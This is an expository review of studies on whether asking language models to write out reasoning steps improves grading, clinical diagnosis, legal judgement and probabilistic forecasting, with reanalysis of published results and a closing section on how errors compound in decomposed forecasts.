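| Model | Separate grades, most likely score | Separate grades, average score | Direct choice between the two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 / 84.0 | 87.4 / 88.0 | 88.6 / 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 / 72.2 | 72.7 / 79.3 | 74.2 / 68.6 |
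| Mistral-7B | 60.4 / 62.7 | 63.8 / 72.1 | 63.9 / 59.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 / 66.0 | 64.6 / 75.2 | 69.7 / 48.8 |

The results in the last column also involve averaging over the model's probabilities. When models gave separate grades, leaving out the steps improved agreement by an average of 1.4 points when Wang and colleagues used the most likely score, and by 6.5 points when they used the average score. Across all the settings in which models gave scores, grading without steps was better in 30 of 40 comparisons that used the average score.

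The three small models did worse without written steps when choosing between two answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that weighing two texts at once is harder, so a small model gains more from reasoning than it loses from the reduced spread in its judgements. GPT-4o apparently didn't need the steps on RewardBench, although its direct choices were slightly better with them on a second benchmark.

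Reading the whole distribution of scores still seems good practice. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that it usually beat taking a single score. The advice for someone who sees only the written grade is less clear, because written steps had only a small effect on the most likely score.

Other studies have found that graders do better when they reason. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), models averaged 84.45 on a multilingual grading benchmark with their thinking mode on, against 75.57 with it off. Answer length also affected their grades less with thinking on. This result doesn't contradict the narrowing that Wang and colleagues found, because a trained thinking mode differs from a request for a brief explanation.

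*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how consistent graders' verdicts were. Most models became less consistent when the explanation was removed, but on difficult pairs a few of the strongest stayed as consistent or became more so. Consistency is only a partial substitute for accuracy. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model graders agreed with one another far more than the human graders did, but the pattern they shared differed from the human graders' pattern.

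Some tasks require predicting how much people disagree. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked models what share of human annotators would, for example, call a post hateful. Step-by-step prompts brought ordinary models closer to the actual share in 72% of matched comparisons on random items, and in 70% on items where people were sharply divided.

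Written steps can narrow the spread of a model's probabilities over possible scores and still help it estimate how divided people are. The prompts asked the models to consider why people might disagree, and a model that has listed two readings of a post can then give an estimate such as "60%". Asking directly for the share of people who would give a particular verdict also worked much better than sampling ten verdicts and counting them. Reasoning models trained on problems with a single correct answer did worse than ordinary models. On the divisive items, Ni and colleagues found that the reasoning models came closer to the true share in only 18% of comparisons.

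### Diagnosis and legal decisions

The largest clinical comparison, *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), tested 95 models on 87 tasks based on health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. A step-by-step prompt lowered the average score of 82 models. GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 44.8 to 43.3. The largest gain was 2.2 points, and weaker models generally lost more.

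These averages are only a rough measure of how written steps affect diagnosis. Many of the tasks involve extracting names and events from a record or summarising it, and the summaries are scored by the words they share with a reference text. Unreadable answers may also explain part of the loss, since in one analysis the researchers had to leave out models that gave valid replies less than 90% of the time when asked for steps. For the direct answers, the models were only asked to skip the steps, and some, such as DeepSeek-R1, reason before replying anyway.

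Wu and colleagues sorted four models' replies by length and found that the relative loss grew as the reasoning got longer, from roughly 5% to 15% for GPT-4o. Direct answers to the same items declined much less, so the difficulty of the records probably doesn't explain all of the loss. The loss was smaller where the reasoning stuck to medical concepts that appeared in the record.

On three tasks of diagnosing patients or predicting their deaths, a grading model found unsupported claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's chains of thought and in 23% to 28% of those from three other models. A clinician checked a sample and agreed with nearly all of the grading model's flags. In some cases, a model had treated a patient's past illness as a current one. A mistake like that becomes part of the text from which the model produces its answer.

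*Real-world performance of open-source large language models in diabetes diagnosis* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the kind of diagnosis matters. The study tried four prompts, ranging from a plain question to a step-by-step prompt, on the discharge summaries of 11,329 patients at one hospital, with the diagnoses removed.

Written steps gave the best average results for metabolic syndrome. The diagnosis requires at least three of five findings, which a model can check one by one and count: a large waist, high blood sugar, high blood pressure, high triglycerides and low HDL cholesterol. For example, a man with diabetes, a 95 cm waist and triglycerides of 1.9 mmol/L has three of them, so he has the syndrome even if his blood pressure and HDL are normal.

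For diabetic kidney disease, simpler prompts did better. The diagnosis requires raised urine protein for more than three months and the exclusion of other kidney diseases, which a single discharge summary may not establish. One of the two main urine measurements was missing from 64% of the records and the other from 59%, and written steps can't make up for missing test results.

The plain question was also best on average for identifying the type of diabetes, a judgement based on how the illness began, progressed and responded to treatment. The best model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.951. However, written steps helped this model recognise the rare types, which it otherwise tended to mistake for type 2.

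Counting was unreliable even with explicit criteria. Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 list the findings for metabolic syndrome before giving its diagnosis. In half of the cases where it listed three or more, the study counted the diagnosis as wrong. Some of these may not be the model's mistakes, because the study took its correct answers from an automatic search of recorded diagnoses. A patient who met the criteria but whose doctor never wrote "metabolic syndrome" would count as not having it. The highest single score for this condition, 0.650, came from a prompt that supplied the criteria without asking for step-by-step reasoning.

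Two smaller clinical studies are neutral or more favourable to written steps. *Enhancing privacy-preserving deployable large language models for perioperative complication detection* found that adding a field for reasoning before the diagnosis significantly helped several general models detect complications around surgery, but barely changed the results of reasoning models. In *Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis*, the model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 55% of cases when given a step-by-step prompt, compared with 61% for human experts, but accuracy did not differ overall between the methods compared.

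There is less evidence on legal decisions. Sprague and colleagues found one of their ten largest gains outside mathematics and logic on a benchmark of legal arguments, which they attributed to the amount of reasoning it requires. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, people rated how comprehensive the models' reasoning was on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The ratings had almost no correlation (0.08) with whether the model predicted the outcome correctly, though only 60 instances were rated, so a modest relationship can't be ruled out.

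### Tasks on which deliberation harms people

Psychologists have found that people do worse on some tasks when they put their thinking into words. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) adapted six of these tasks for models and found that writing out steps clearly hurt performance on three of them.

Written steps reduced accuracy most on artificial grammar problems. In each problem, the model saw 15 strings of letters that followed a hidden pattern and had to judge whether a new string followed it too. People can often judge this correctly without being able to explain how. GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time with direct answers and 64.4% with steps; guessing would score 50%. On a smaller set of the same problems, the early reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7%, while GPT-4o scored 94.0% with direct answers. The effect varied a lot between models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet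 scored slightly higher with steps.

*Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025) also found that GPT-4o learned artificial grammars more accurately than o3-mini, a reasoning model. But the two models differ in more than whether they reason, so the comparisons within a single model are better evidence.

In another task, the model saw a face and had to find the same person among five pictures. The pictures were chosen to fit the same verbal description, such as "short brown hair, green eyes", so the description could not identify the right one. All six models tested did worse when they wrote out steps, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 51.2%.

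In the remaining harmful task, models had to learn which of two groups each of ten vehicles belonged to, with feedback after every guess and repeated passes through the list. One feature predicted the group 80% of the time, while the licence plate identified each vehicle exactly. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes to get the whole list right when it answered directly, compared with 12.5 when it wrote out steps. With steps, it often never got the whole list right and levelled off at about eight out of ten. It seems to have kept reasoning from the rule that was usually right, even though the correct answers were already in the conversation. When Liu and colleagues told the models to match licence plates, writing out steps no longer put them at a disadvantage.

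The researchers chose these tasks because they expected written steps to hurt performance, so the size of the losses is a poor guide to judgement tasks in general. The models tested also date from 2024, and the strongest current models can't be made to answer without thinking. But the results show that writing out steps can make a model much worse at a task it can already do.

### When there is something to work through

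People do worse on the other three tasks in the same study when they deliberate, but writing steps did not consistently harm the models' performance. The clearest contrast with the grammar task came from a choice between four apartments, each described by a long list of good, bad and neutral features. People who deliberate probably choose badly because they can't hold all the features in mind, whereas a model has the whole list in its prompt and can add up the good and bad points. When the best apartment stood out clearly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it 81% of the time without steps and 95% with them, and GPT-4o went from 80% to 87%. One open model did far worse with steps, mostly because it often failed to give an answer.

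Steps also helped some models to follow a rule. When the task was to say whether two statements contradict each other, steps raised GPT-4o's score from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of statements. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had the best score on that set without steps, fell from 73.2% to 68.2%. Steps made no significant difference on the last task, where the model had to estimate how much water to add to an empty cup so that, when it and a cup already holding water were tilted, the water would reach both rims at the same angle.

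Written steps can also help when a question requires combining facts. "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" is easy once you have written down when Aristotle lived and when laptops were invented. Sprague and colleagues tested 14 models on two benchmarks designed to require several steps. With written steps, 10 models improved significantly on StrategyQA, which consists of such questions, and 6 did on a collection of puzzles that includes the murder mysteries.

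*When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for some of this. It treats a chain of thought as a sequence of moves between states and finds that steps help more when each move follows the same rule, because evidence for that rule builds up along the way. Long addition uses the same carrying rule for every digit, and checking a patient against five thresholds is similarly repetitive. Grading an essay involves quite different judgements, such as whether the argument holds and whether the style suits the reader.

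Someone deciding whether to ask for steps could first try to write down the criteria. If that is easy and the information is available, the model can work through the criteria in steps. If the answer rests on an overall impression, the model has to turn that impression into reasons, and the reasons that are easy to state may be the wrong ones. For example, a model grading essays might reward clear headings over a good argument.

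This is only a rough guide. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of commonsense questions, found that extended thinking helped models work out what a speaker meant in a social setting, even though that task hardly involves applying criteria. It hurt on some trick questions where the first answer was right and further thought gave the model a chance to change it. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) studied questions about what other people believe or intend and found that moderate reasoning worked best. Long reasoning tended to accompany wrong answers, perhaps because those questions were harder, but limiting its length helped.

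### Asking a model to think again

Another way to get more thought is to ask for it after the model has answered. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2025) asked three models 187 yes/no questions about cause and effect, requesting a direct answer and then writing, "Please think again carefully."

GPT-4o kept 83% of its answers and did not become less accurate. GPT-4-turbo kept 39% and Mistral Large 2 kept 13%, and both became less accurate. Mistral's first answers were right about 68% of the time, so changing them all would have left 32% right. The answers it changed were right only 36% of the time after the change, which means it had almost no ability to pick out its mistakes. These figures imply that its second answers were right about 44% of the time overall, which is worse than guessing.

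The wording of the request seems to have affected the results more than the extra thinking did. In another version, Pawitan and Holmes first asked the model how confident it was, then explained that they always ask for a double-check. Mistral kept 98% of its answers, and its accuracy stayed at 68%. GPT-4-turbo kept 65%, and its accuracy fell from 71% to 65%. A bare request to think again may act as a hint that the first answer was wrong.

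The experiment is weak evidence against step-by-step prompts because the researchers also told the models to be brief, which limited how much reasoning they could write. When the researchers used a structured reasoning method from the start, accuracy rose slightly, and GPT-4-turbo and Mistral became much less likely to change their answers when asked to reconsider.

### Choosing when to reason

If steps help with some questions and not others, a model could answer directly first and reason only when it seems unsure. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, tested this with three open models on seven datasets, from commonsense questions to mathematics. They compared four signals of confidence:

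- the confidence the model states
- how probable the tokens of its answer were
- the gap between its two most probable tokens
- the probability it gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is correct

The method could cut the use of reasoning by 25% to 30% with about the same accuracy, given a suitable signal and a threshold set on separate questions. But no signal worked everywhere. The gap between tokens was useful for GPT-OSS-20B, whose stated confidence was often a worse guide than choosing questions at random. The probability of "true" worked best for Qwen3-32B, and no signal reliably beat random choice for Qwen3-8B.

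Lewis-Lim and colleagues also calculated the effect of a perfect signal, which would have GPT-OSS-20B reason only when its direct answer was wrong. The model would have been about 5% more accurate than if it had always reasoned, and it would have reasoned on fewer than half of the questions.

The savings were largest on commonsense and similar questions, and small on mathematics, where the models needed steps most of the time. This is less encouraging for judgement tasks than it seems, because where steps add nothing on average, never using them saves more than any signal can. A signal is useful there only if it identifies the questions where steps do help.

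Low confidence may not identify the questions where written steps would help, because it shows that an answer could be wrong without showing that steps would improve it. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right on one question with or without steps, because the outcome is close to a coin flip. On another question, steps would raise its chance from 60% to 90%. A rule that uses steps where confidence is lowest would choose the first question before the second. To do better, a developer would have to estimate how much steps improve accuracy, by collecting answers with and without them to similar questions whose outcomes are known.

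## Step-by-step prompts compared with direct forecasts of events

The broadest test of prompts for forecasting is by Schoenegger and colleagues, published in June 2025. They asked four models 100 yes/no questions about events in December 2024, putting each question in 38 ways, always in a single request. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Their training data ended in July 2024 or earlier, so none could have read the outcomes. The researchers preregistered their analysis, which makes it harder to select flattering results afterwards.

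The control prompt was "Please answer the following question with a probabilistic estimate expressed between 0% and 100%", plus an instruction to use the format "Forecast: X%". The step-by-step prompt began with "Approach this question step-by-step, explaining your reasoning at each stage", followed by a request for the same kind of percentage.

Most of the other 36 prompts also changed the control by only a few sentences. These five matter most here:

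- **Frequency-based:** "Out of 100 similar cases, in how many would the event occur?"
- **Base rate first:** start from how often similar events have happened, then adjust for this case.
- **Event decomposition:** break the forecast into key events, estimate each one and combine the estimates, all in one reply.
- **Bayesian reasoning:** start with a prior probability and revise it by Bayes' rule after each new piece of information.
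- **Propose-evaluate-select:** write five candidate answers with reasons, weigh them and pick the most promising.

The table gives the results for these prompts. Negative changes in Brier score are improvements.

| Prompt | Mean forecast | Mean distance from 50% (points) | Brier change, main analysis | Brier change, simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 45.3% | 13.4 | – | – |
| Frequency-based | 42.7% | 15.2 | −0.014 | −0.019 |
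| Base rate first | 42.8% | 15.9 | −0.011 | −0.016 |
| Step by step | 43.5% | 17.2 | −0.011 | −0.016 |
| Event decomposition | 46.0% | 16.7 | +0.007 | +0.002 |
| Bayesian reasoning | 47.6% | 19.9 | +0.030 | +0.025 |
| Propose-evaluate-select | 47.0% | 17.5 | +0.033 | +0.028 |

The main analysis is a regression that gives each question and each model its own offset, so the effect of an unusual question or model is less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the prompt. Only Bayesian reasoning and propose-evaluate-select differed significantly from the control, and both made the forecasts worse. Neither the step-by-step prompt nor event decomposition had a significant effect.

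Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that models imitate the form of Bayesian updating without doing the underlying reasoning. Propose-evaluate-select has a more basic flaw because it selects one of five forecasts, when averaging them would cancel some of the random error.

### Why the two analyses disagree

The last two columns of the table differ by 0.005 in every row, probably because the regression compared each prompt with the average of the other prompts tested. The paper presents the estimates as differences from the control, but the main-analysis estimates for all 37 prompts add up to almost exactly zero, as expected from such a comparison, while the simple differences from the control average −0.005. A second study in the same paper has the same pattern, with a gap of 0.007 or 0.008. If this explanation is right, −0.016 is the better estimate of how the step-by-step prompt compared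 with a direct request.

The paper also seems to correct its p-values twice. Researchers who test 37 prompts at the 5% level can expect about two false positives, so they use a stricter threshold for significance. The step-by-step prompt's test statistic of −2.04 corresponds to an ordinary p-value of 0.04. The paper lists the uncorrected value as 0.253, which is what a correction would produce, and the corrected value as 0.774. A single correction already makes the result non-significant, so the conclusion is the same either way.

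The simpler analysis was a t-test on the average differences from the control. After correction, three prompts showed significant gains: frequency-based, base rate first and "step-back", in which the model states a general principle before forecasting. The step-by-step prompt narrowly missed significance, with a corrected p-value of 0.086. Its average gain was the same as that of base rate first, but its differences from the control varied more (a standard deviation of 0.128, compared with 0.106), which made the evidence for a gain weaker.

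The t-test overstates the evidence for both prompts because it treats about 390 differences as independent, although four models answered the same 100 questions. If those differences carry only as much information as about 160 independent ones, as estimated earlier, the test statistic for the "base rate first" prompt shrinks from −2.97 to about −1.9. That falls short of the usual significance threshold, even before correcting for the number of prompts.

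### Base rates and the level of the forecasts

There is good reason to expect base rates to help, because human forecasters often overweight the details of a case, and starting from past frequencies counteracts this. In the banana question, a model that begins with the fungus and its spread may never estimate how often a dominant crop variety loses its majority within ten years.

Some prompts may also have scored better partly because they led the models to give lower probabilities. Both base-rate prompts lowered the average forecast by about 2.5 points. Across the 37 prompts, those with higher average forecasts tended to have worse scores, with a correlation of about 0.66 in the published averages.

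If 35% of the events happened, subtracting 2.5 points from every control forecast would improve the Brier score by about 0.0045, roughly a quarter of the gain from the base-rate-first prompt. This adjustment requires no thought about past cases. The rest of the gain, if it is real, would have to come from changes that differ between questions.

Other ways of using past cases had smaller effects. A prompt to estimate and weigh several reference classes (groups of comparable cases) lowered the simple average by 0.009, and a prompt to reason from one similar past event lowered it by 0.007. These differences are too small to rank the prompts, but they don't support the idea that more elaborate use of base rates works better.

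### Bolder forecasts

With the step-by-step prompt, forecasts were an average of 17.2 points away from 50%, up from 13.4. With the Bayesian reasoning prompt, the average was 19.9 points. Calling the model "a highly accurate superforecaster", without instructions to reason, also raised the average, to 17.1 points.

Bolder forecasts improve the score only if they move towards the outcome often enough. The published averages make it possible to work out whether they did. The Brier score can be written as

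Brier = 0.25 + mean(x²) − mean(s)

where x is the forecast's distance from 50%, and s is the same distance with a plus sign if the forecast was on the right side of 50% and a minus sign if it was on the wrong side. For example, a forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores 0.25 + 0.04 − 0.20 = 0.09, the same as (1 − 0.7)². Every step away from 50% has a certain cost, in x², and an uncertain benefit, in s.

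The mean and spread of the forecasts give an average x² of 0.036 for the control and 0.053 for the step-by-step prompt. This increase alone would have worsened the step-by-step score by 0.017. The score instead improved by 0.016, so the average of s must have risen by 0.033. The forecasts moved 3.8 points further from 50%, with a net movement of 3.3 points towards the right answer.

With Bayesian reasoning, forecasts moved 6.5 points further from 50%, but the calculated net movement towards the right answer was only 0.2 points. Event decomposition was not much better. Forecasts moved 3.3 points further from 50%, with a net movement of 0.6 points towards the right answer.

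These figures suggest that the step-by-step prompt did more than make the model's forecasts more extreme. The control forecasts had a Brier score of about 0.22, judging by the published averages. Moving each of them 28% further from 50% would have made them as extreme as the step-by-step forecasts, but would have worsened their score by about 0.005 instead of improving it.

The published averages are not enough to tell whether calibration improved, because checking it requires knowing what share of events happened at each forecast probability. Bolder forecasts can get a similar score by replacing underconfidence with overconfidence.

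### Longer prompts and reasoning models

Developers rarely use prompts as short as these, so Schoenegger and colleagues ran a second study with 18 compound prompts on the same 100 questions. Some combined the more promising prompts from the first study, and others came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic prompt-writing tools or from earlier forecasting research. The researchers also added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini.

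No compound prompt significantly improved the forecasts. The best one in the main analysis, with an effect of −0.009, combined all the promising ideas from research on human judgement. Combining the base-rate-first prompt with the step-by-step prompt had a simple average effect of −0.007, less than half of what each had achieved alone in the first study. If the original gains had been reliable, the combination should probably have done at least as well as either prompt alone.

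This study also included close copies of the direct and step-by-step prompts that Karger and colleagues use in ForecastBench. The simple averages were −0.002 for the direct prompt and −0.004 for the step-by-step prompt, so the page of reasons for "yes" and "no" improved the average by 0.002 at most. Detecting a difference that small would take tens of thousands of independent questions.

One compound prompt, the conditional odds-ratio prompt that superforecasters wrote for ForecastBench, made forecasts significantly worse in the main analysis, at +0.023 (+0.016 in the simple average). The model gives odds for the event, writes two or three related statements, gives new odds assuming each statement is true, and then settles on final odds.

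The prompt requests a forecast that assumes an event happens, but not the event's probability or the forecast if it doesn't happen, both of which are needed to calculate the final forecast. Suppose a model gives the Cavendish a 15% chance of losing its majority, and a 40% chance if the fungus devastates Ecuador, the largest exporter. If devastation has a 30% chance, the forecast without it must be about 4%, since 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.04 is about 0.15. Without those two numbers, the vivid 40% may pull the final forecast up. Forecasts from this prompt did average 50%, while the models' overall averages ranged from 41.5% to 44.8%.

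In the second study, the reasoning models did slightly worse than GPT-4o, which does no hidden reasoning. Across all the prompts, o1 scored 0.216 and o1-mini 0.217, compared with 0.208 for GPT-4o. The models differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean test of reasoning, but it provides no evidence that longer reasoning would have improved these forecasts.

### What the questions allowed

The models received the question but no news, and on many questions recent news would have helped more than reasoning. One question was whether the 90-day average of a US overnight interest rate would rise between December 8 and December 15, 2024. The Federal Reserve had been cutting rates since September, so the average was almost bound to fall. A model whose training data ended in 2023 could not have learned of those cuts by reasoning.

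Other questions were close to coin flips even for someone who had read the news, such as whether the average temperature at a weather station in central France would be higher on December 15 than on December 8. Still others had a nearly certain answer. A direct forecast of whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea before the end of the year, for example, should already be near zero. If a set has many questions like these, step-by-step prompts could help on only a few of the questions, and including the rest shrinks the average benefit.

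The comparison may also understate the benefit, because the control prompt asked models to answer directly but could not ensure that they did. If models reasoned in a third of their control replies, and those replies were as good as the step-by-step ones, the measured gain would be two thirds of the true one. The measured change of −0.016 would then reflect a true change of −0.024.

Finally, 100 questions leave a wide margin of error. With the same allowance for overlap between the models, the 95% confidence interval for the step-by-step prompt runs from about −0.036 to +0.004. A serious loss is therefore unlikely, but the benefit could be anything from zero to more than the gap between many pairs of models. Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that prompts have a negligible effect on forecasts. That is reasonable advice for someone hoping that a better prompt will transform a weak forecaster,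 but the data are also compatible with a useful gain from the step-by-step prompt.

### Results from 2024

An older comparison used more questions. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested 14 models on 914 questions from forecasting platforms, without giving them news. They wrote several prompts for each format, chose the best one on separate questions and reported its score on the test questions, which is fairer than comparing two arbitrary wordings. Their step-by-step prompts gave the model a "scratchpad" to fill in before its forecast. The table shows the Brier score of the best model in each series.

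| Model | Direct | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 0.208 | 0.209 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.220 | 0.215 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.226 | 0.268 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.238 | 0.238 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.243 | 0.230 |

With step-by-step prompts, Gemini Pro improved a little, Llama 2 became worse than a constant answer of 50%, and the other three models barely changed. An average of several models' forecasts, with the extremes removed, scored 0.208 with direct prompts, which matched the best single model, and 0.224 with step-by-step prompts, which did not.

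These scores were all far from the human crowd's 0.149. Halawi and colleagues' full system, which added news searches, further training and averaging, reached 0.179. They kept written reasoning in that system because they expected forecasts to need more computation than a direct answer allows. Their baseline results offer little support for this when forecasts are made without news.

Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, found a more negative result. They tested Google's PaLM 2 on questions from the company's internal prediction market, using 78 events that were still open on August 1, 2022. A basic prompt scored 0.122, better than the market's 0.133. Every strategy borrowed from good human forecasters did worse than the basic prompt:

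- considering both sides scored 0.155
- starting from base rates scored 0.156
- averaging invented personas scored 0.171
- breaking the event into parts scored 0.190

The strategy that supplied news headlines scored closest to the basic prompt, at 0.124. These strategies used chains of separate calls, so they are only indirect evidence about single prompts. The closest comparison using a single request is a longer forecasting prompt from another team, which scored 0.148.

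Pratt and colleagues then asked PaLM 2 to forecast the same events with and without first writing a rationale. The probabilities were consistently higher with the rationale. Only about a quarter of the events happened, so higher forecasts were usually less accurate. The researchers therefore suspect that the basic prompt did better because PaLM 2 tended to give low probabilities, not because it forecast well.

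The researchers also confirmed the tendency by rewording each event as its opposite. The model's average probabilities for the event and its opposite were about 25% and 60%. These should add up to 100%, but totalled only about 86%.

The researchers also calculated a weighted score that gives equal total weight to events that happened and events that did not. On this measure, the market beat every prompt, scoring 0.175 against the basic prompt's 0.196. But this correction penalizes forecasters for knowing that most events on the list won't happen. The best constant forecast becomes 50%, even though only a quarter of the events occur.

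The basic prompt's forecasts must have separated likely events from unlikely ones to some extent, so a tendency to forecast low probabilities can't fully explain their success. Giving every event a 25% chance would have scored about 0.19, much worse than the basic prompt's 0.122. The breakdown strategy did only about as well as that constant forecast.

Written reasoning raised PaLM 2's forecast probabilities but slightly lowered the average forecast in Schoenegger and colleagues' study, so steps do not consistently move forecasts in one direction. A shift in either direction will look like a gain in skill on one question set and a loss on another, depending on how many of the events happen.

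### ForecastBench's paired scores

ForecastBench tests some models with both a direct and a step-by-step prompt on the same questions. Karger and colleagues' 2024 results seem to favour step-by-step prompts, which were used in eight of the top ten entries on the full set of 1,000 questions. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also given the current market price, or the latest value for questions about statistics, it scored 0.143 with a direct prompt and 0.123 with a step-by-step one (lower is better).

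The advantage was smaller on the 200 questions that people also answered, where the same model scored 0.131 and 0.122. For GPT-4 Turbo, the order reversed between the two sets. On the full set, its step-by-step forecasts scored 0.126, while its direct forecasts were outside the top ten, which ended at 0.143. On the smaller set, its direct forecasts scored 0.128, while its step-by-step forecasts were outside the top ten, which ended at 0.137.

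The likely reason is that half of the full set consists of combination questions, and the smaller set has none. A combination question pairs two events and requires four probabilities: that both happen, that only the first does, that only the second does, and that neither does. If the events are independent and have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the answers are 0.18, 0.42, 0.12 and 0.28. Written steps help most with calculations like these, so part of the apparent improvement in forecasting may come from more accurate multiplication.

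Results for newer models are less favourable to step-by-step prompts. TakeOverBench's *Political strategy* page reproduces ForecastBench results for models released up to August 2025, on its own scale where higher is better. Of the eleven models listed with both prompts and with access to market prices in each case, seven did better with the direct prompt and four with the step-by-step prompt.

OpenAI's reasoning models showed the most consistent declines with the step-by-step prompt. Compared with the direct prompt, o3 fell from 20% to 14%, o3-mini from 12% to 4%, and o4-mini from 11% to 4%. These models reason before replying under either prompt, so the step-by-step prompt only adds a particular procedure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 15% to 19% and GPT-4.1 from 10% to 13%. The declines were not limited to reasoning models, since DeepSeek-V3, which is not one, fell from 8% to 1%.

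These comparisons are a poor test of judgement because the models could see the market price. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. A direct prompt may make it easier to copy the price, while writing out arguments gives the model reasons to depart from it.

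Departing from the market price is usually a mistake. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed scores on ForecastBench's Brier Index, where 100 is perfect and an uninformed forecaster gets 50. ForecastBench's own models had a median score of 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price itself would have scored about 70.9. A prompt that led a model to copy the price more closely would therefore improve its score without improving its judgement.

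TakeOverBench's page lists only two models tested with both direct and step-by-step prompts and without market prices. The direct prompt did slightly better for both, at 8% against 6% for o3 and 6% against 3% for GPT-4.5. These differences are too small and too few to show which prompt is better. There may not be many more such comparisons, because according to Dominus the organisers plan to retire the leaderboard for models that forecast without market prices.

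The index in Dominus's figures is (1 − √Brier) × 100, so the rise from 51.5 to 68.1 corresponds to an improvement of about 0.13 in Brier score. This is around eight times the 0.016 that the step-by-step prompt gained over the control in Schoenegger and colleagues' simple average. A market price is unusually good information because it already contains other people's forecasts, but the comparison helps explain why developers spend more effort on information than on prompt wording.

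### Comparisons from 2026

More recent comparisons suggest that accuracy depends mainly on the model and the information it has. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, an overview of Metaculus's forecasting tournaments, reports that the biggest difference between entries in the first four quarters was whether they used a frontier model. Simple entries that made one request to such a model reached the top five, ahead of many systems that were more elaborate.

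A simple method tied with a complicated one for second place on ForecastBench in January 2026, according to *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds. xAI gave its model the question and search tools, then averaged eight forecasts. Cassi, a forecasting company, used separate steps to generate sub-questions, find and filter news, make forecasts with several models and review the result.

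By July, Cassi's system led the AI entries. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute counted it among several entries that were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The comparison is less reliable because its human forecasts date from 2024.

None of these contests isolates the effect of written steps. The entries differ in their models, tools and number of forecasts, and current models often reason before they answer even when the prompt doesn't ask them to. A cleaner test would give one model the same news with both kinds of prompt, use several hundred questions that are neither unpredictable nor obvious, and withhold the market price. It would also need to compare one step-by-step forecast with an average of direct ones, since xAI's entry did well by taking a simple mean of eight forecasts.

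## How errors combine when a judgement is split into parts

When a question is split into parts, the estimate for each part can be wrong, and the formula that combines the estimates affects whether those errors shrink or grow in the final answer. This helps explain how a sensible-sounding method can fail to improve forecasts, as the event-decomposition prompt did in Schoenegger and colleagues' study.

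Forecasters mainly use three formulas. For an event that needs several things to happen, they multiply the probabilities of each step, given that the earlier steps have happened. For an event that could happen under different circumstances, they estimate its probability in each scenario and average the results, weighted by how likely each scenario is. For an amount, they multiply quantities. For example, a country's banana exports equal the area planted, times the yield per hectare, times the share sold abroad.

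### Multiplying along a chain

If an event requires A, B and C, its probability is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

This rule is exact, so any error in the result comes from the numbers put into it. Suppose an event requires five steps and a model gives each a 90% probability, which makes the forecast 0.9⁵, or 59%. If the true figure for each step is 80%, the event's real probability is 0.8⁵, or 33%. Overestimating each step by ten points therefore makes the forecast 26 points too high. An error of that size adds about 0.07 to the expected Brier score, compared with 0.01 for a ten-point error.

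The forecast is this far off because all five errors are in the same direction. If three of the steps had a true probability of 80% and the other two were certain, the estimate for each step would still be off by ten points, but the event's true probability would be 51% and the forecast would be only eight points too high.

Multiplying the probabilities of unlikely links shrinks errors measured in percentage points. The banana chain used 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, which gave 0.09. If each of those is ten points too low, the true product is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, about 0.17. The forecast is then less than eight points too low, which adds only about 0.006 to the expected Brier score. But the true probability is nearly twice the forecast, so anyone who used the forecast to price insurance against the event would lose a lot of money.

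### Chains that come out too low

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. As the Alignment Forum's entry *multiple stage fallacy* recounts, Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6%. By late March, Trump had passed four stages and prediction markets put his chances at 75%, whereas a 50% chance at each of the two remaining stages would have given him 25%.

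Trump went on to win the nomination. That alone doesn't show that 2% was wrong, since unlikely things happen. But the market price suggests that the stages were not independent, because a candidate who survives the early ones is probably stronger than he looked.

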